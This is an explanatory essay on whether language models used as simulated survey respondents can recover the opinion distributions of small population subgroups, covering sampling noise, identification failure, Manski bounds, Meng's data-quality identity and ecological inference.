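# Whether language models trained on text can recover the value distributions of small population subgroups

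## What it means to recover a group's distribution of values

A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict how a passage continues. Social scientists and market researchers now use these models in place of survey respondents. They describe a person to the model (for example, a woman in her thirties), ask it a survey question, and record the answer as if that person had given it. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, call this practice silicon sampling. Researchers use it to estimate how opinions are distributed in a population, to test a questionnaire before giving it to real people, and to study groups that are hard to recruit.

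Simulating survey respondents with a language model is most tempting for groups that are hard to recruit, but the results for these groups are also the hardest to check. A polling firm would need months to find a thousand rural widows with postgraduate degrees, if it could find them at all, while a model can simulate a thousand in an afternoon. Whether the simulated answers are useful depends on what the model could have learned about such women from text.

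### The target

A cell is a subgroup defined by one or more traits, such as rural women over 65. Its conditional opinion distribution, written p(answer | question, cell), is the share of the cell's members who hold each possible answer to a question. Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026), in *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, write this distribution as P(y|x), where y is the answer and x combines the question with the person's traits.

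Matching a group's average answer is a much weaker achievement than matching its distribution. If everyone in one village picks 3 on a five-point scale, while in the next village half the people pick 1 and half pick 5, the averages are the same even though the first village agrees and the second is sharply divided. The most common answer can also hide disagreement, since it can be the same for a group that splits 51 to 49 as for one that splits 99 to 1. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) found that text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model tuned on human feedback, tended to give only the dominant view of certain groups, with approval of Joe Biden above 99%. Such answers can't be used to estimate how much dissent a policy would meet. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) also treats matching the spread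 of answers, as well as the mean, as a requirement for simulations, and reports that model answers vary much less than human ones.

Kumagae and Kaneko point out that a simulator can match the distribution of answers to each question and still produce respondents whose combinations of answers no real person holds. Matching single-question distributions is therefore a minimum requirement, but most of the evidence concerns it, and it is already demanding for small cells.

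### The surveys, and how quickly they run out of people

The best estimates of the true shares come from surveys. Pew Research Center runs the American Trends Panel, a standing panel of randomly selected US adults recruited by post from a national list of addresses. According to its *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026), 10,091 of the 11,190 panelists sampled for the May 2026 wave responded. Santurkar and colleagues turned 15 of the panel's polls into OpinionQA, a test set of 1,498 multiple-choice questions with the recorded answers of 60 US demographic groups. Outside the United States, the usual source is the World Values Survey. According to the Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey*, it has run in waves since 1981 and covered over 120 countries. Its 2017–2022 wave set an effective sample of 1,200 people for most countries and at least 1,500 for very large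 and diverse ones.

These surveys also have selection problems. Pew's response rate is 3% after counting refusals at recruitment and later dropouts. But Pew weights the answers, starting from each panelist's probability of recruitment and then adjusting to match census figures on age, education, race and other characteristics. No such probabilities are available for the people whose writing ends up in a collection of web text.

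What surveys lack is people. Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026), in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, sorted Pew's respondents by age (4 bands), gender (2), race (6), income (5), party (3), religion (5) and education (6). The number of full combinations is

4 × 2 × 6 × 5 × 3 × 5 × 6 = 21,600.

The waves they used had between 2,524 and 10,221 respondents. Even the largest would average less than half a respondent per combination of the seven traits, and getting 30 people in every combination would take at least 648,000 respondents. In the actual population, with more than 250 million adults in the country, an average combination holds over 11,000 people. Samples can be small with fewer than seven traits too. Rennard and Xypolopoulos note that a single wave contains roughly thirty Black Republicans.

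### From text to a simulated answer

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. At each position in its training text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might follow, and training adjusts its internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that did follow. The model's penalty at each position is the negative logarithm of that probability. The average penalty over the text is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies with which each token follows each context.

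A language model that learned its training text perfectly would, given the words "I farm in rural Mississippi, and I think that", reproduce how such sentences continue in that text. Mississippi farmers wrote some of those sentences, but novelists, columnists and people making a joke wrote others, and the training objective rewards the model for predicting all of them. Estimating the share of Mississippi farmers who hold a view therefore requires an assumption about who writes and how candidly, and the dispute is mostly about that assumption.

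A model at this stage is called a base model. Developers usually tune it further to follow instructions and suit people's preferences, and the result is called a post-trained model. Ziems and colleagues used base models for their comparison across model families because post-training tends to narrow the spread of opinions a model gives.

To simulate a respondent, the researcher puts the traits into the prompt. Santurkar and colleagues supplied the trait as the answer to an earlier survey question, as a short free-text biography, or as an instruction to pretend to be a member of the group. They then took the probabilities the model gave to the answer letters, left out refusals, and rescaled the rest to sum to one. This method works only if the developer exposes the probabilities. Rennard and Xypolopoulos mostly had the model distribute 1,000 hypothetical people with the given profile across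 the options. A researcher can also have the model play one person at a time, many times over, and count the answers.

### Scoring the answer

Total variation distance is the share of answers that would have to change for two distributions to match. To compute it, take the difference in share for each option, drop the signs, add up and halve. Rennard and Xypolopoulos give an example from a Pew question on how much people worry about paying their bills:

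| | A lot | A little | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 34% | 40% | 26% |
| Earning $100,000 or more | 12% | 43% | 45% |
| Difference (points) | −22 | +3 | +19 |

The absolute differences add up to 44, and half of that is 22. This means 22 of every 100 high earners would have to change their answers for the group's distribution to match the country's.

The measure ignores the order of the options. If everybody in a group answers "a great deal", a model that puts everyone on "a fair amount" scores as badly as one that puts everyone on "not at all". For this reason, Santurkar and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance, which also accounts for how far apart answers are on the scale. Scores from different studies can't be compared without checking which measure each study used.

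Small cells bring a further difficulty, because the survey they supply is itself a rough estimate. Imagine a simulator that has the high earners' shares exactly right, at 12, 43 and 45 percent, and a survey that reached only 30 of them. One person more or fewer on an option moves the survey's figure by 3.3 points, so the two will disagree through luck alone. For a random sample of n people, with true shares p₁, p₂ and so on, Rennard and Xypolopoulos approximate the expected disagreement as

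$$E[\mathrm{TV}] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi n}}\;\sum_i \sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}$$

With n = 30 this comes to 0.096, so even a perfect simulator would show an error of nearly 10 points, all of it from sampling noise. This noise floor falls only with the square root of the sample size, and bringing it down to 2 points takes about 690 respondents. The same authors measured the average distance between a religious group and the whole population on Pew's questions at about 9 points, so in a cell of 30 the noise is as large as the differences one hopes to find. Scoring a model on small cells without allowing for this floor counts sampling error as model error.

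### The case against text, and two replies

The sceptical argument starts with whose writing models learn from. In *Recalibrating the Compass*, a review of language models in social research, Peng and Yang (2025) observe that web-scale training text mostly reflects English-speaking, educated and affluent people. Models therefore simulate the views of rural populations and minority-language communities less accurately, and they give more weight to views that circulate widely online than to views people voice offline. Peng and Yang compare this to a survey with a faulty sampling frame, the list from which a pollster draws names.

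People who do write may not be candid, so the view stated in the text may differ from the held view, the one they would report if they had no reason to shade it. Survey researchers call the pull towards respectable answers social desirability bias. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) examines this bias in simulated samples and warns that a closer match to a survey may reflect real knowledge of a subgroup or merely answers nudged towards a plausible target. That warning concerns the models' outputs, and the sceptic has the same worry about the text they are trained on.

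The strong form of the argument, which goes beyond Peng and Yang's "less accurately", is that two populations with different opinions could produce the same text, in which case no amount of text or model size would be enough to tell them apart.

Some researchers reply that the simulations work. *Tastes without distinction* (2026) recounts the case made in 2023 by the political scientist Lisa Argyle and colleagues. They argued that a model holds a fine-grained record of how ideas, attitudes and circumstances go together, and that a suitable description of a person can draw out answers that correlate with those of distinct subpopulations. They called this property algorithmic fidelity. The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) finds that researchers disagree. Many report a persistent mismatch between models and human opinion, while others hold that good prompts, calibration and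 further training can bring a model's distributions close to a group's. Good matches are evidence, but they are available only for groups large enough to survey, and the groups people most want to simulate have no survey to match. A match can also be easy to achieve, as in work cited by Peng and Yang where models predicted votes well largely because the prompt had already given the person's party or ideology.

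The other reply is that larger models may close the gap. Ziems and colleagues tested 85 models trained on the same web text, with computing budgets that differed by a factor of up to a hundred, and found that prediction error on World Values Survey answers fell steadily as compute rose. They grouped respondents by combinations of seven traits, with at least 30 answers per question, so the result is relevant to narrow groups. If error keeps falling, models may be able to recover information that now seems to be missing from the text. But gains were slower for populations that English web text covers poorly, and a steady trend over a hundredfold range of compute doesn't establish whether error will eventually level off, or at what level.

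### Three ways to go wrong

The sceptic and the optimist often argue past each other because a poor score can have three quite different causes.

Suppose a restaurant served 1,000 people last year and 100 of them left reviews, 80 of which were favourable. If we know nothing about how the other 900 diners compare with the reviewers, anywhere from 80 to 980 of the 1,000 may have enjoyed their meal. Another year of reviews from the same sort of diner would not narrow the range. This is called identification failure: the data cannot distinguish between the possibilities, no matter how much we collect. Narrowing the range requires either a different kind of data, such as a survey of randomly chosen diners, or a defensible assumption about those who didn't leave reviews. Without either, we can only report the range.

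Estimation error is more familiar. A teacher who guesses the share of left-handers in a town from one class of 20 children will probably be off, and will do better with ten classes. In a language model, more text, parameters or computing power can reduce this error. So can a better statistical method, such as one that improves estimates for subgroups with little data by also using data from similar subgroups with more.

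Elicitation failure occurs when a model contains information that its answers don't reflect. Researchers can get at this information by changing the prompt, going back to the base model, or reading it from the model's internal activity before it reaches the output. *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?* reports a gap between a model's internal information and its answers, and traces it to the last step, where the model converts its internal state into words.

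A single accuracy figure combines estimation error, elicitation failure and identification failure. When text-davinci-003 gave Biden more than 99% approval, a lack of relevant text might have been the cause. But Santurkar and colleagues also found that tuning on human feedback made the mismatch with public opinion worse, which suggests that at least part of the error arose after pretraining. Larger models and better elicitation methods can remove the first two kinds of error. An error that remains may be an identification failure, but its persistence doesn't prove this, since any finite model might still improve. Proof requires reasoning about the data and showing that two populations with different opinions would have written the same text.

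## Theory: what text can determine when only some people write

An identification failure is easiest to see without estimation error, so suppose a base model has unlimited training text and computing power and matches the frequencies in its text exactly. Given a passage in which a member of some group starts discussing a proposed policy, the model continues with support as often as such passages in its training text do. The gap between that frequency and the group's actual support can be calculated.

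### What unlimited text teaches a model

Number the members of a group from 1 to N. Let yᵢ be 1 if member i supports the policy and 0 if she doesn't, and let wᵢ be the number of passages she writes about it, which for most people is zero. The researcher wants p, the average of y over all the members. The ideal model gives something else:

$$q = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,y_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here a person counts once for every passage she writes. Subtracting p from q leaves

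$$q - p = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, y)}{\bar{w}}$$

where w̄ is the average number of passages per member. The covariance is positive if supporters write more than opponents do, and negative if they write less. The ideal model is therefore right when the amount people write is unrelated to their opinion, and wrong otherwise. For a question with several possible answers, the same formula applies to each answer in turn.

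The formula also requires that the passages come from members of the group, that members write what they actually think, and that at least one member writes. If none do, both sums are zero and the model has to extrapolate from people who share some of the group's traits, which is a different inference with its own problems.

Even among people who write, differences in how much they write can distort the estimate. Suppose seven of ten writers are in favour. If one opponent writes nine passages and everyone else writes one, only 7 of the 18 passages are favourable, and the ideal model's estimate of support is 39% instead of 70%. To keep the arithmetic simple, the examples below assume that each writer contributes equally.

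### Two populations, one body of text

Let θ stand for the whole state of a population, meaning what each person thinks and who writes. Let P_θ be the distribution of text that such a population produces, and ψ(θ) the quantity of interest, here the share who support the policy. The quantity is identified if

$$P_\theta = P_{\theta'} \;\Rightarrow\; \psi(\theta) = \psi(\theta')$$

for every pair of populations that the assumptions allow. To prove that a quantity is not identified, one needs only a single pair with the same text and different values of ψ.

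Two populations can produce the same text but differ in how many people support a policy. If a tenth of each population writes, and 70% of the writers support the policy, overall support still depends on the non-writers. In the first population, 70% of the non-writers also support it, so overall support is 0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 70% = 70%. In the second, 30% of the non-writers support it, so overall support is 0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 30% = 34%. The writers are the same people with the same opinions in both populations, so they produce the same text.

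Any method that takes only this text as input must return the same number for both populations. Their true values are 36 points apart, so that number will be at least 18 points off for one of them. This holds for a word count, today's models and the ideal model.

The second population is realistic. Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026), in *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, cite research showing that customers with extreme opinions are the most likely to leave reviews, and that people at both ends of the earnings scale are the least likely to report their income. In both cases, whether someone answers depends on what the answer would be.

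### Reporting a range

The earlier restaurant example followed the economist Charles Manski's approach to missing answers, which is to ask which values remain possible. Write f for the share of the group who write, q for support among writers and r for support among non-writers. Then

$$p = f\,q + (1-f)\,r$$

The text determines q but not r, which can be anything from 0 to 1. With f = 0.1 and q = 0.7, support in the whole group is lowest if every non-writer is opposed, at 0.07 + 0 = 7%, and highest if every non-writer is in favour, at 0.07 + 0.90 = 97%. These bounds are sharp, meaning that populations with any level of support between them could have produced the same text, so no analysis can narrow them from the text alone.

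The width of the range is 1 − f, the share who don't write. Here it is 90 points, and it would fall to 10 only if nine in ten members wrote. For answers on a scale from 1 to M, Chen and colleagues give the width of the range for the average as (M − 1) times the missing share. On a five-point scale with 90% missing, the width is 3.6 of the 4 available points. The total variation distance between the whole group's distribution of answers and the writers' distribution can be anything up to 0.9, depending on how far the non-writers differ from the writers.

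Even this range depends on the writing share f, which can't be calculated from the text alone. A pollster knows how many people refused to take part, but a collection of web text doesn't show how many members of a group wrote nothing. Estimating f requires outside data, for example a census of the group combined with a count of how many of its members write. If f could be close to zero, the bounds run from almost 0 to almost 100%.

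Horowitz and Manski (1995) state that, except in special cases, determining a population figure from a survey with non-response requires untestable assumptions about the missing people, although the figure can be bounded without them. Critics usually object that such bounds are too wide to use, which is fair when 90% of people are missing. A modest assumption narrows the bounds considerably. If support among non-writers were within 20 points of support among writers, r would lie between 50% and 90%, and p between 52% and 88%. But the 20-point limit would have to come from knowledge about non-writers, which the text does not contain.

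### How much a small imbalance costs

The bounds allow for the worst case, and actual differences between writers and non-writers may be mild. An identity due to the statistician Xiao-Li Meng gives the exact error for a difference of any size. It starts from the covariance formula above, with w replaced by R, which is 1 for people whose opinion is on record and 0 for everyone else. A covariance is a correlation times two standard deviations. The standard deviation of R is √(f(1−f)) and its average is f, so dividing gives

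$$q - p = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma$$

*Building Representative Miniatures out of Non-representative Big Data* (Meng, 2022) labels the three factors data quality (ρ, the correlation between holding the opinion and being on record), data quantity (the square root, which measures how scarce the data are) and problem difficulty (σ, the spread of opinion in the group). The identity is exact and involves no randomness.

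A random sample of n people has a typical error of about σ/√n. Setting this equal to the error in the identity gives the size of the random sample that would do equally well:

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} \approx \frac{f}{1-f} \times \frac{1}{\rho^2}$$

If 1% of a population is on record and the correlation is 0.005, the effective sample size is 0.0101 × 40,000, or about 400 people. *Six Statistical Senses* (2022) applies the formula to the US electorate, where 1% is about 2.3 million potential voters. Their recorded opinions would estimate Donald Trump's vote share no better than the answers of 400 randomly chosen voters who respond fully and truthfully. The typical error is about 2.5 percentage points in both cases. The 0.005 is a rounded estimate from a large online election survey in 2016, for which Meng puts the correlation for Trump support at −0.0043.

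In the example with a tenth of the group writing, the correlations are far larger:

| Support among non-writers | Support in the whole group | Error of the text (points) | Correlation ρ | Equivalent random sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7% | +63 | 0.82 | under 1 |
| 30% | 34% | +36 | 0.25 | 2 |
| 60% | 61% | +9 | 0.06 | 29 |
| 70% | 70% | 0 | 0 | no error |
| 100% | 97% | −27 | −0.53 | under 1 |

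If 30% of non-writers support the policy, everything the writers ever wrote estimates overall support about as accurately as a random sample of two people. Even if the gap between writers and non-writers is only ten points, the equivalent random sample is just 29 people.

The error grows when some people write more than others. Meng's version of the identity for weighted samples replaces f with a smaller number, f/(1 + c²), where c is the standard deviation of the weights among recorded people divided by their mean. If writers' output varies enough that c = 2, a writing share of 1% is equivalent to 0.2%, and the same correlation produces more than twice the error.

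The loss from 2.3 million to 400 should not be applied to small cells, though. Even a random draw produces some correlation by chance, on the order of 1/√N according to *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026), a review of estimates for small areas. For 230 million voters that is 0.00007, so a correlation of 0.005 is about 75 times larger than expected by chance. For a cell of 11,000 people, the chance correlation is about 0.0095, and 0.005 would not stand out from it. If 1% of such a cell is on record, that's 110 people, and the sampling error of up to 5 points exceeds the 2.5 points due to selection. A mild imbalance therefore matters less, relative to sampling error, in a small cell than in a whole country. But nobody has shown that the imbalance in web text is as mild as in an election survey, whose organisers took care over whom they recruited.

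### A finite error and an unknowable one

The error in Meng's identity shrinks as more people go on record. With half the population recorded and ρ still at 0.005, it falls to a quarter of a percentage point, and with everyone recorded it is zero. So the result doesn't prove on its own that big data can't reveal opinions, although people sometimes cite it as proof.

This is an identification failure because ρ cannot be determined from text. The correlation is defined over the whole population, including the people who aren't on record, and *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) notes that it can't be estimated from the sample alone. It can be calculated afterwards if the true population figure is known. Bradley and colleagues (2021) did this in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* for surveys that asked Americans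 whether they had been vaccinated. *Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to their paper, explains that they took official counts from the Centers for Disease Control as the truth and used them with each survey's estimate to calculate ρ. There is no official count of opinions to use in the same way.

If 1% of people write and we assume that ρ is between −0.005 and 0.005, Meng's identity puts the true share within 2.5 points of the writers' share. If we assume nothing about ρ, Manski's bounds leave a range of 99 points. Gathering more text from the same writers doesn't help us decide whether to accept the assumption. *No Free Delivery Service* (2024), which studies the limits of passively collected social data, reaches a similar conclusion by comparing "possible worlds". It also cites Meng's finding that collecting more data is a very inefficient way to make up for poor sampling.

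### Assumptions that bring the answer back

Researchers most often assume that selection is ignorable given traits, meaning that among people of the same age, sex, education and so on, those who write and those who don't have the same distribution of opinions. Suppose half the group is under 40, and that 16% of the younger half and 4% of the older half write, which is a tenth of the group overall. Support is 80% among the young and 30% among the old. Four writers in five are young, so support among writers is 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 30% = 70%, as before. Weighting the two age groups equally, to match their census shares, gives 55%. If the assumption holds, this is the right answer, and the text and the census are enough to find it.

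Silicon sampling relies on the same assumption, which usually goes unstated. A researcher who draws personas in census proportions and prompts a model with each is reweighting text by traits. This corrects for young people writing more, but not for differences in views between people with the same traits who write and those who don't. For example, a 70-year-old may write because a policy makes her angry, while her neighbour of the same age, sex and schooling doesn't mind it and writes nothing. Adding more traits makes the assumption more plausible but leaves fewer writers in each cell, and the narrowest cells may have none.

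Meng describes an estimator that combines a model of who gets recorded with a model of what people think, using a separate random sample that records traits but not opinions. The estimator is unbiased if either model is right, even if the user doesn't know which. Both models still depend on the assumption that selection is ignorable.

A defender of text can object that polls depend on the same kind of assumption. By Manski's arithmetic, Pew's 3% response rate leaves a range 97 points wide, wider than in the example where a tenth of people write, yet few people discard Pew's results for that reason. Bradley (2023), in *Quantifying and mitigating selection bias in probability and nonprobability samples*, argues that modern survey research has no true probability samples left, and that the useful question is how much selection bias a sample has and how far one can correct it. I think the objection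 is a good reply to anyone who rejects text only because its bounds are wide.

But polls, unlike web text, start with randomly chosen invitees, which keeps ρ small at that stage, and are regularly checked against elections and official counts. Bradley lists some of the polls' misses, including those in the 2016 and 2020 US elections.

Another approach is to find something that changes how many people write without affecting what they think. Suppose cable engineers happened to reach some villages years before others, so that 10% of people write in the late villages and 60% in the early ones, with the same mix of opinions in both. If 70% of writers in the late villages support the policy, support among all villagers lies between 7% and 97%. If 50% of writers in the early villages support it, the range is 30% to 70%. Both ranges must contain the same true value, so it lies between 30% and 70%.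 Narrowing this to a single number requires a place where almost everybody writes, or a further assumption about how the share of people who write relates to the opinions of those who do. Good examples are also scarce, because most things that get people online, such as money, schooling or a move to the city, could change their opinions too.

The most direct remedy is an outside survey that reaches non-writers. If 100 randomly chosen members of the group all answered, the estimate would fall within about 10 points of the group's true support in 95 samples out of 100. Unlimited text left a range of 90 points. But the correction may not carry over to other questions. In the 2016 election survey, Meng found that the correlation between responding and supporting a candidate was −0.0043 for Trump and −0.0001 for Hillary Clinton, among the same respondents. Checking the sample against Clinton's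 result would therefore have revealed almost none of the bias in the estimate of Trump's support.

### Whether a published survey counts as text

The two-population example counts only text by members of the group. Training data also includes text about them, such as survey reports. If a pollster interviewed the whole group and published the result, the published figure would be 70% in one population and 34% in the other. The two populations would then no longer produce the same text, and the text would determine the level of support.

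Whether a group's values are "unidentifiable from text" therefore depends on what counts as text. The claim follows from the arithmetic above if text means only what the group's members write, some members don't write, and nothing ties their opinions to those of the members who do. If text means everything on the web, the claim is empirical, and it is false for any cell and question on which somebody has published a sound survey. Published results for small cells are rare because surveys reach too few of their members. Separate tables for Black respondents and for Republicans are common, but estimating the views of Black Republicans from them requires a further inference.

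Other writing about non-writers gives partial evidence of their values. For example, a columnist who reports that her village hates a policy tells us something about neighbours who never post. But she may have talked mostly to people who agree with her, so she could have written the same column even if most of the village supported the policy. Such text helps to the extent that we know how the writer gathered the information. Survey reports are unusual because they describe their method.

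A simulated respondent may not reflect a survey result even when the training text includes it. Suppose 70% of a group's first-person passages are in favour, but a published survey found only 34% of the group in favour. An ideal model would continue a first-person prompt the way those passages continue, so its simulated respondents would be in favour 70% of the time. Asked what share the survey found in favour, the same model would answer 34%, so the simulated respondents' error is an elicitation failure. Real models blend their sources, and how much a persona prompt draws on survey reports is an empirical question. When it does draw on them, the model is repeating the survey's result, and agreement with that survey is no evidence that the model could estimate the values of a subgroup nobody has surveyed.

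### The case for treating a model as an estimator

Some theory points the other way. Haobo Yang (2026), in *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data*, a preprint that has not been through peer review, treats a language model as a statistical estimator of the average response in each of a fixed set of conditions. A condition could be an experimental treatment or a group of people. Yang splits the model's error into three parts:

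- representation bias, which remains if no setting of the model's parameters can express the true distribution;
- statistical error, from having a finite amount of training data;
- optimisation error, from training that stops short of the best fit.

Under Yang's assumptions, the last two vanish as the data grow, and the model converges to the closest approximation to the training distribution that it can express. If the model is flexible enough, representation bias also vanishes. The model's estimate then converges to the true average for each condition, and no other predictor has a lower expected squared error.

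This is a precise version of the optimist's hope, and the assumptions carry the weight. The training data must behave like a representative random sample of the target population, and every condition of interest must appear in them. Yang names selection bias in web data as a violation and works out the cost. If the average response in condition k is μₖ in the training population and μ′ₖ in the target population, the model's squared error keeps a permanent excess of

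$$G = \sum_k p'_k\,(\mu'_k - \mu_k)^2$$

where p′ₖ is the share of the target population in condition k. In the example with 70% in the text and 34% in the group, G is 0.36², or about 0.13. More training data can't reduce it, and in a scaling study it would show up as a floor. The sceptic and Yang thus agree on the mathematics and differ on whether web text resembles a random sample of the people one wants to know about.

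Yang calls a mismatch of 0.05 between the averages negligible because it adds only 0.0025 to the squared error, while differences between individuals typically add 0.01 to 0.10. That comparison makes sense for predicting one person's answer. But individual variation doesn't matter to a researcher estimating the share of a group that gives an answer, and a gap of 0.05 puts that estimate off by 5 percentage points. On Pew's questions, the average religious group differs from the country by only about 9 points.

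The theory also implies that simulation can increase statistical power, since a model can supply a thousand answers as easily as a hundred. In one of Yang's examples, going from 100 to 1,000 respondents raises the chance of detecting a small effect from 52% to over 99.9%. But if the model is biased, the extra answers make the wrong result look more certain. Meng (2018), in *Statistical paradises and paradoxes in big data (I)*, named this the big data paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves." For example, a thousand simulated respondents from the ideal model would put support at 70%, give or take 3 points, a range that excludes the true 34%.

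Yang's claims cover only averages and explicitly exclude whole distributions. On a yes-or-no question, the average determines the whole distribution, but on a five-point scale, a united village and a divided one can have the same average. To detect bias, Yang recommends comparing the model's answers with human answers to the same questions, which again requires an outside survey.

### Measurements that narrow the range

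Chen and colleagues use language models more modestly. They study a company's customer ratings, which many customers never leave. But the company has a transcript of every customer's conversation with its service desk, and a language model can score each transcript. They use these scores to narrow Manski's bounds, without assuming that the scores are accurate.

To apply the method to the two populations above, suppose every member of the group, writer or not, has phoned a council helpline, and a model marks each call as sounding favourable to the policy or not. Among writers, whose opinions are known, it marks 80% of supporters and 30% of opponents as favourable. Assume it would mark non-writers with the same opinions at the same rates. If 70% of non-writers support the policy, the model should mark 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 30% = 65% of their calls as favourable. If 30% support it, the model should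 mark 45%. The share of favourable marks among non-writers therefore shows which population is the real one, even though the marks are often wrong about individuals.

The assumption is that, once a person's true opinion and recorded traits are known, the mark carries no further information about whether she responds. Chen and colleagues call a measurement with this property a weak shadow variable, "weak" because it need not distinguish all the possible answers. A yes-or-no mark can't fully distinguish five levels of satisfaction, so the method returns a range by searching for the lowest and highest averages that fit both the observed ratings and the marks. This range is never wider than Manski's. Data can't confirm the assumption directly, but Chen and colleagues provide a way to widen the range according to how badly one suspects the assumption fails.

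They tested the method on 3,300 Chinese customer-service conversations from the retailer JD.com, which human annotators had rated from 1 to 5. Because all the ratings were known, the researchers chose which to hide by having language models play customers and report how likely each was to leave a rating. Without the marks, the average range was 2.05 points wide, which by their formula means about half the ratings were hidden. With the marks, it was 0.23 points wide, 89% narrower, and its midpoint missed the true average by 0.06. The result is encouraging, but models simulated the decision to respond, and real customers may stay silent for reasons the simulation doesn't capture.

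Prompts that asked the model to judge the conversation as a neutral auditor gave narrower ranges than prompts that asked it to play the customer (0.222 against 0.255). Chen and colleagues also warn that the persona details used to simulate respondents tend to carry information about who responds, which undermines the assumption. They recommend using models to assess a record of what happened rather than to imitate the person.

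The method needs a record, such as a transcript, for the people whose answers are missing. JD.com has a transcript for every customer, including those who left no rating, but a person who has never written anything leaves no text to score. To apply the method to a group that includes such people, a researcher would need another kind of record of them, such as recorded calls or interviews, and reason to believe that people with the same opinion leave similar records whether or not they write.

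## Theory: predicting a combination of traits from its parts

When nobody in a cell has written anything or answered a survey, a researcher or a language model has to estimate the cell's values from people who share some of its traits. Social scientists worked on this kind of inference decades before language models existed, because they often had totals for places but no records of individuals.

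### What a total reveals about its parts

Robinson's *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950) used the 1930 US census to compare correlations across people with correlations across places. About 10% of foreign-born people aged ten and over were illiterate, compared with 3% of the native-born. Across individuals, the correlation between being foreign-born and being illiterate was 0.118. Across the country's nine regions, the correlation between the percentage foreign-born and the percentage illiterate was −0.619, because immigrants had settled mostly in regions where the native-born were more literate. Someone with only the regional percentages could wrongly conclude that immigrants were more literate than the native-born.

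Inferring how individuals behave from the totals of their groups is now known as the ecological fallacy. The inference can get the sign of a correlation right but its size badly wrong. Using data from a single census, Robinson found a correlation between being Black and being illiterate of 0.203 across individuals, 0.773 across states, and 0.946 across the nine regions. The sign can also reverse. Gelman (2014) describes a modern case in which richer Americans were more likely to vote Republican while richer states leaned Democratic.

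Robinson's explanation was that a table's totals don't determine the numbers inside it. For example, a region's total numbers of immigrants and of illiterate people are consistent with many different numbers of illiterate immigrants.

In 1953 Otis Dudley Duncan and Beverly Davis asked which overlaps between traits are possible when only the total for each trait is known. Suppose that of 1,000 rural people, 400 support a policy and 700 own their homes. If all 300 non-owners support the policy, the other 100 supporters must be owners, so support among owners is 100/700, or 14%. If no non-owners support it, all 400 supporters are owners, and support among owners is 400/700, or 57%. Support among rural homeowners therefore lies between 14% and 57%. If 50 of the 1,000 people are recent immigrants, the 400 supporters could include all or none of them, so support among recent immigrants could be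 anywhere from 0 to 100%.

In general, if a share y of the group supports the policy and the cell makes up a share z of the group, support p in the cell satisfies

$$\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{y-(1-z)}{z}\right)\ \le\ p\ \le\ \min\!\left(1,\ \frac{y}{z}\right)$$

The bounds are almost uninformative for small cells. The upper limit rules something out only if z, the cell's share of the group, is larger than y, the group's level of support, and the lower limit only if z is larger than 1 − y. If a cell makes up 5% of its group, the group's figure therefore narrows the possible range for the cell only when support in the group is below 5% or above 95%.

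*Cross-Level/Ecological Inference* (Cho and Manski, 2008) reproduces Duncan and Davis's example of 409,853 employed women in Chicago in 1940. Of these, 27,601 were nonwhite and 33,674 worked in domestic service. Given only these totals, the share working in domestic service could be anywhere from 1.6% to 8.8% for white women and from 0 to 100% for nonwhite women.

Totals from more places don't remove the problem. Cho and Manski point out that each extra voting precinct adds one equation, linking its racial groups' votes to its overall result, but two new unknowns. A single answer therefore requires an assumption, and the answer can depend on which assumption is chosen. In one of their examples, two precincts are 30% and 45% Black, and vote 60% and 51% Democratic. Two different assumptions fit these totals perfectly. If each race votes Democratic at the same rate in both precincts, the Democrats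 win 19% of Black voters and 78% of white voters. If race makes no difference to how people vote within a precinct, the Democrats win 60% of Black voters in the first precinct.

One compromise is to weaken the assumption and accept a range instead of a single estimate. *Ecological Regression With Partial Identification* lets each group's behaviour vary linearly with its surroundings, derives bounds, and assembles 8,430 datasets with known answers to test those bounds. These datasets can show which assumptions tend to work for the kinds of data they contain, but not that the assumptions hold for a cell whose answer is unknown.

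### Adding up single traits

The natural guess for a combined cell is that each trait shifts opinion by the same amount whatever the other trait is. This is additive composition, and for two traits A and B it gives

$$p(A\text{ and }B)=p(A)+p(B)-p(\text{population})$$

Suppose 50% of a country's people, 54% of its young people and 40% of its rural people support a policy. Being young adds 4 points and being rural subtracts 10, so the rule predicts 54% + 40% − 50% = 44% among young rural people.

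The actual figure may be 34%, in which case the cell has an interaction effect of −10 points. Perhaps the policy pays for city universities, and young people who stayed in the countryside resent it more than their parents do. To see whether the single-trait figures would give this away, suppose that half of all adults count as young and a fifth are rural, with the same age mix in town and country. Here are two populations that fit:

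| Group | Share of adults | Support, no interaction | Support, interaction of −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young rural | 10% | 44% | 34% |
| Young urban | 40% | 56.5% | 59% |
| Older rural | 10% | 36% | 46% |
| Older urban | 40% | 48.5% | 46% |
| All young people | 50% | 54% | 54% |
| All rural people | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Everyone | 100% | 50% | 50% |

The bottom three rows are identical in both populations, so a survey that published only those rows would look the same for both, however many people it interviewed. The published figures give three equations for four unknown cells, and they are consistent with any level of support among young rural people from 0 to 80%. This identification failure does not depend on who writes or how candidly they write.

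Additivity is also not an entirely neutral default, because it double-counts what overlapping traits share. If half the country supports something but only 20% of Republicans and 20% of conservatives do, the rule subtracts 30 points for each trait and predicts −10% support among conservative Republicans. Most Republicans are conservative, so the two 30-point gaps are largely the same gap. A regression that estimates both traits' effects at once avoids this, but it needs data that record both traits for the same people.

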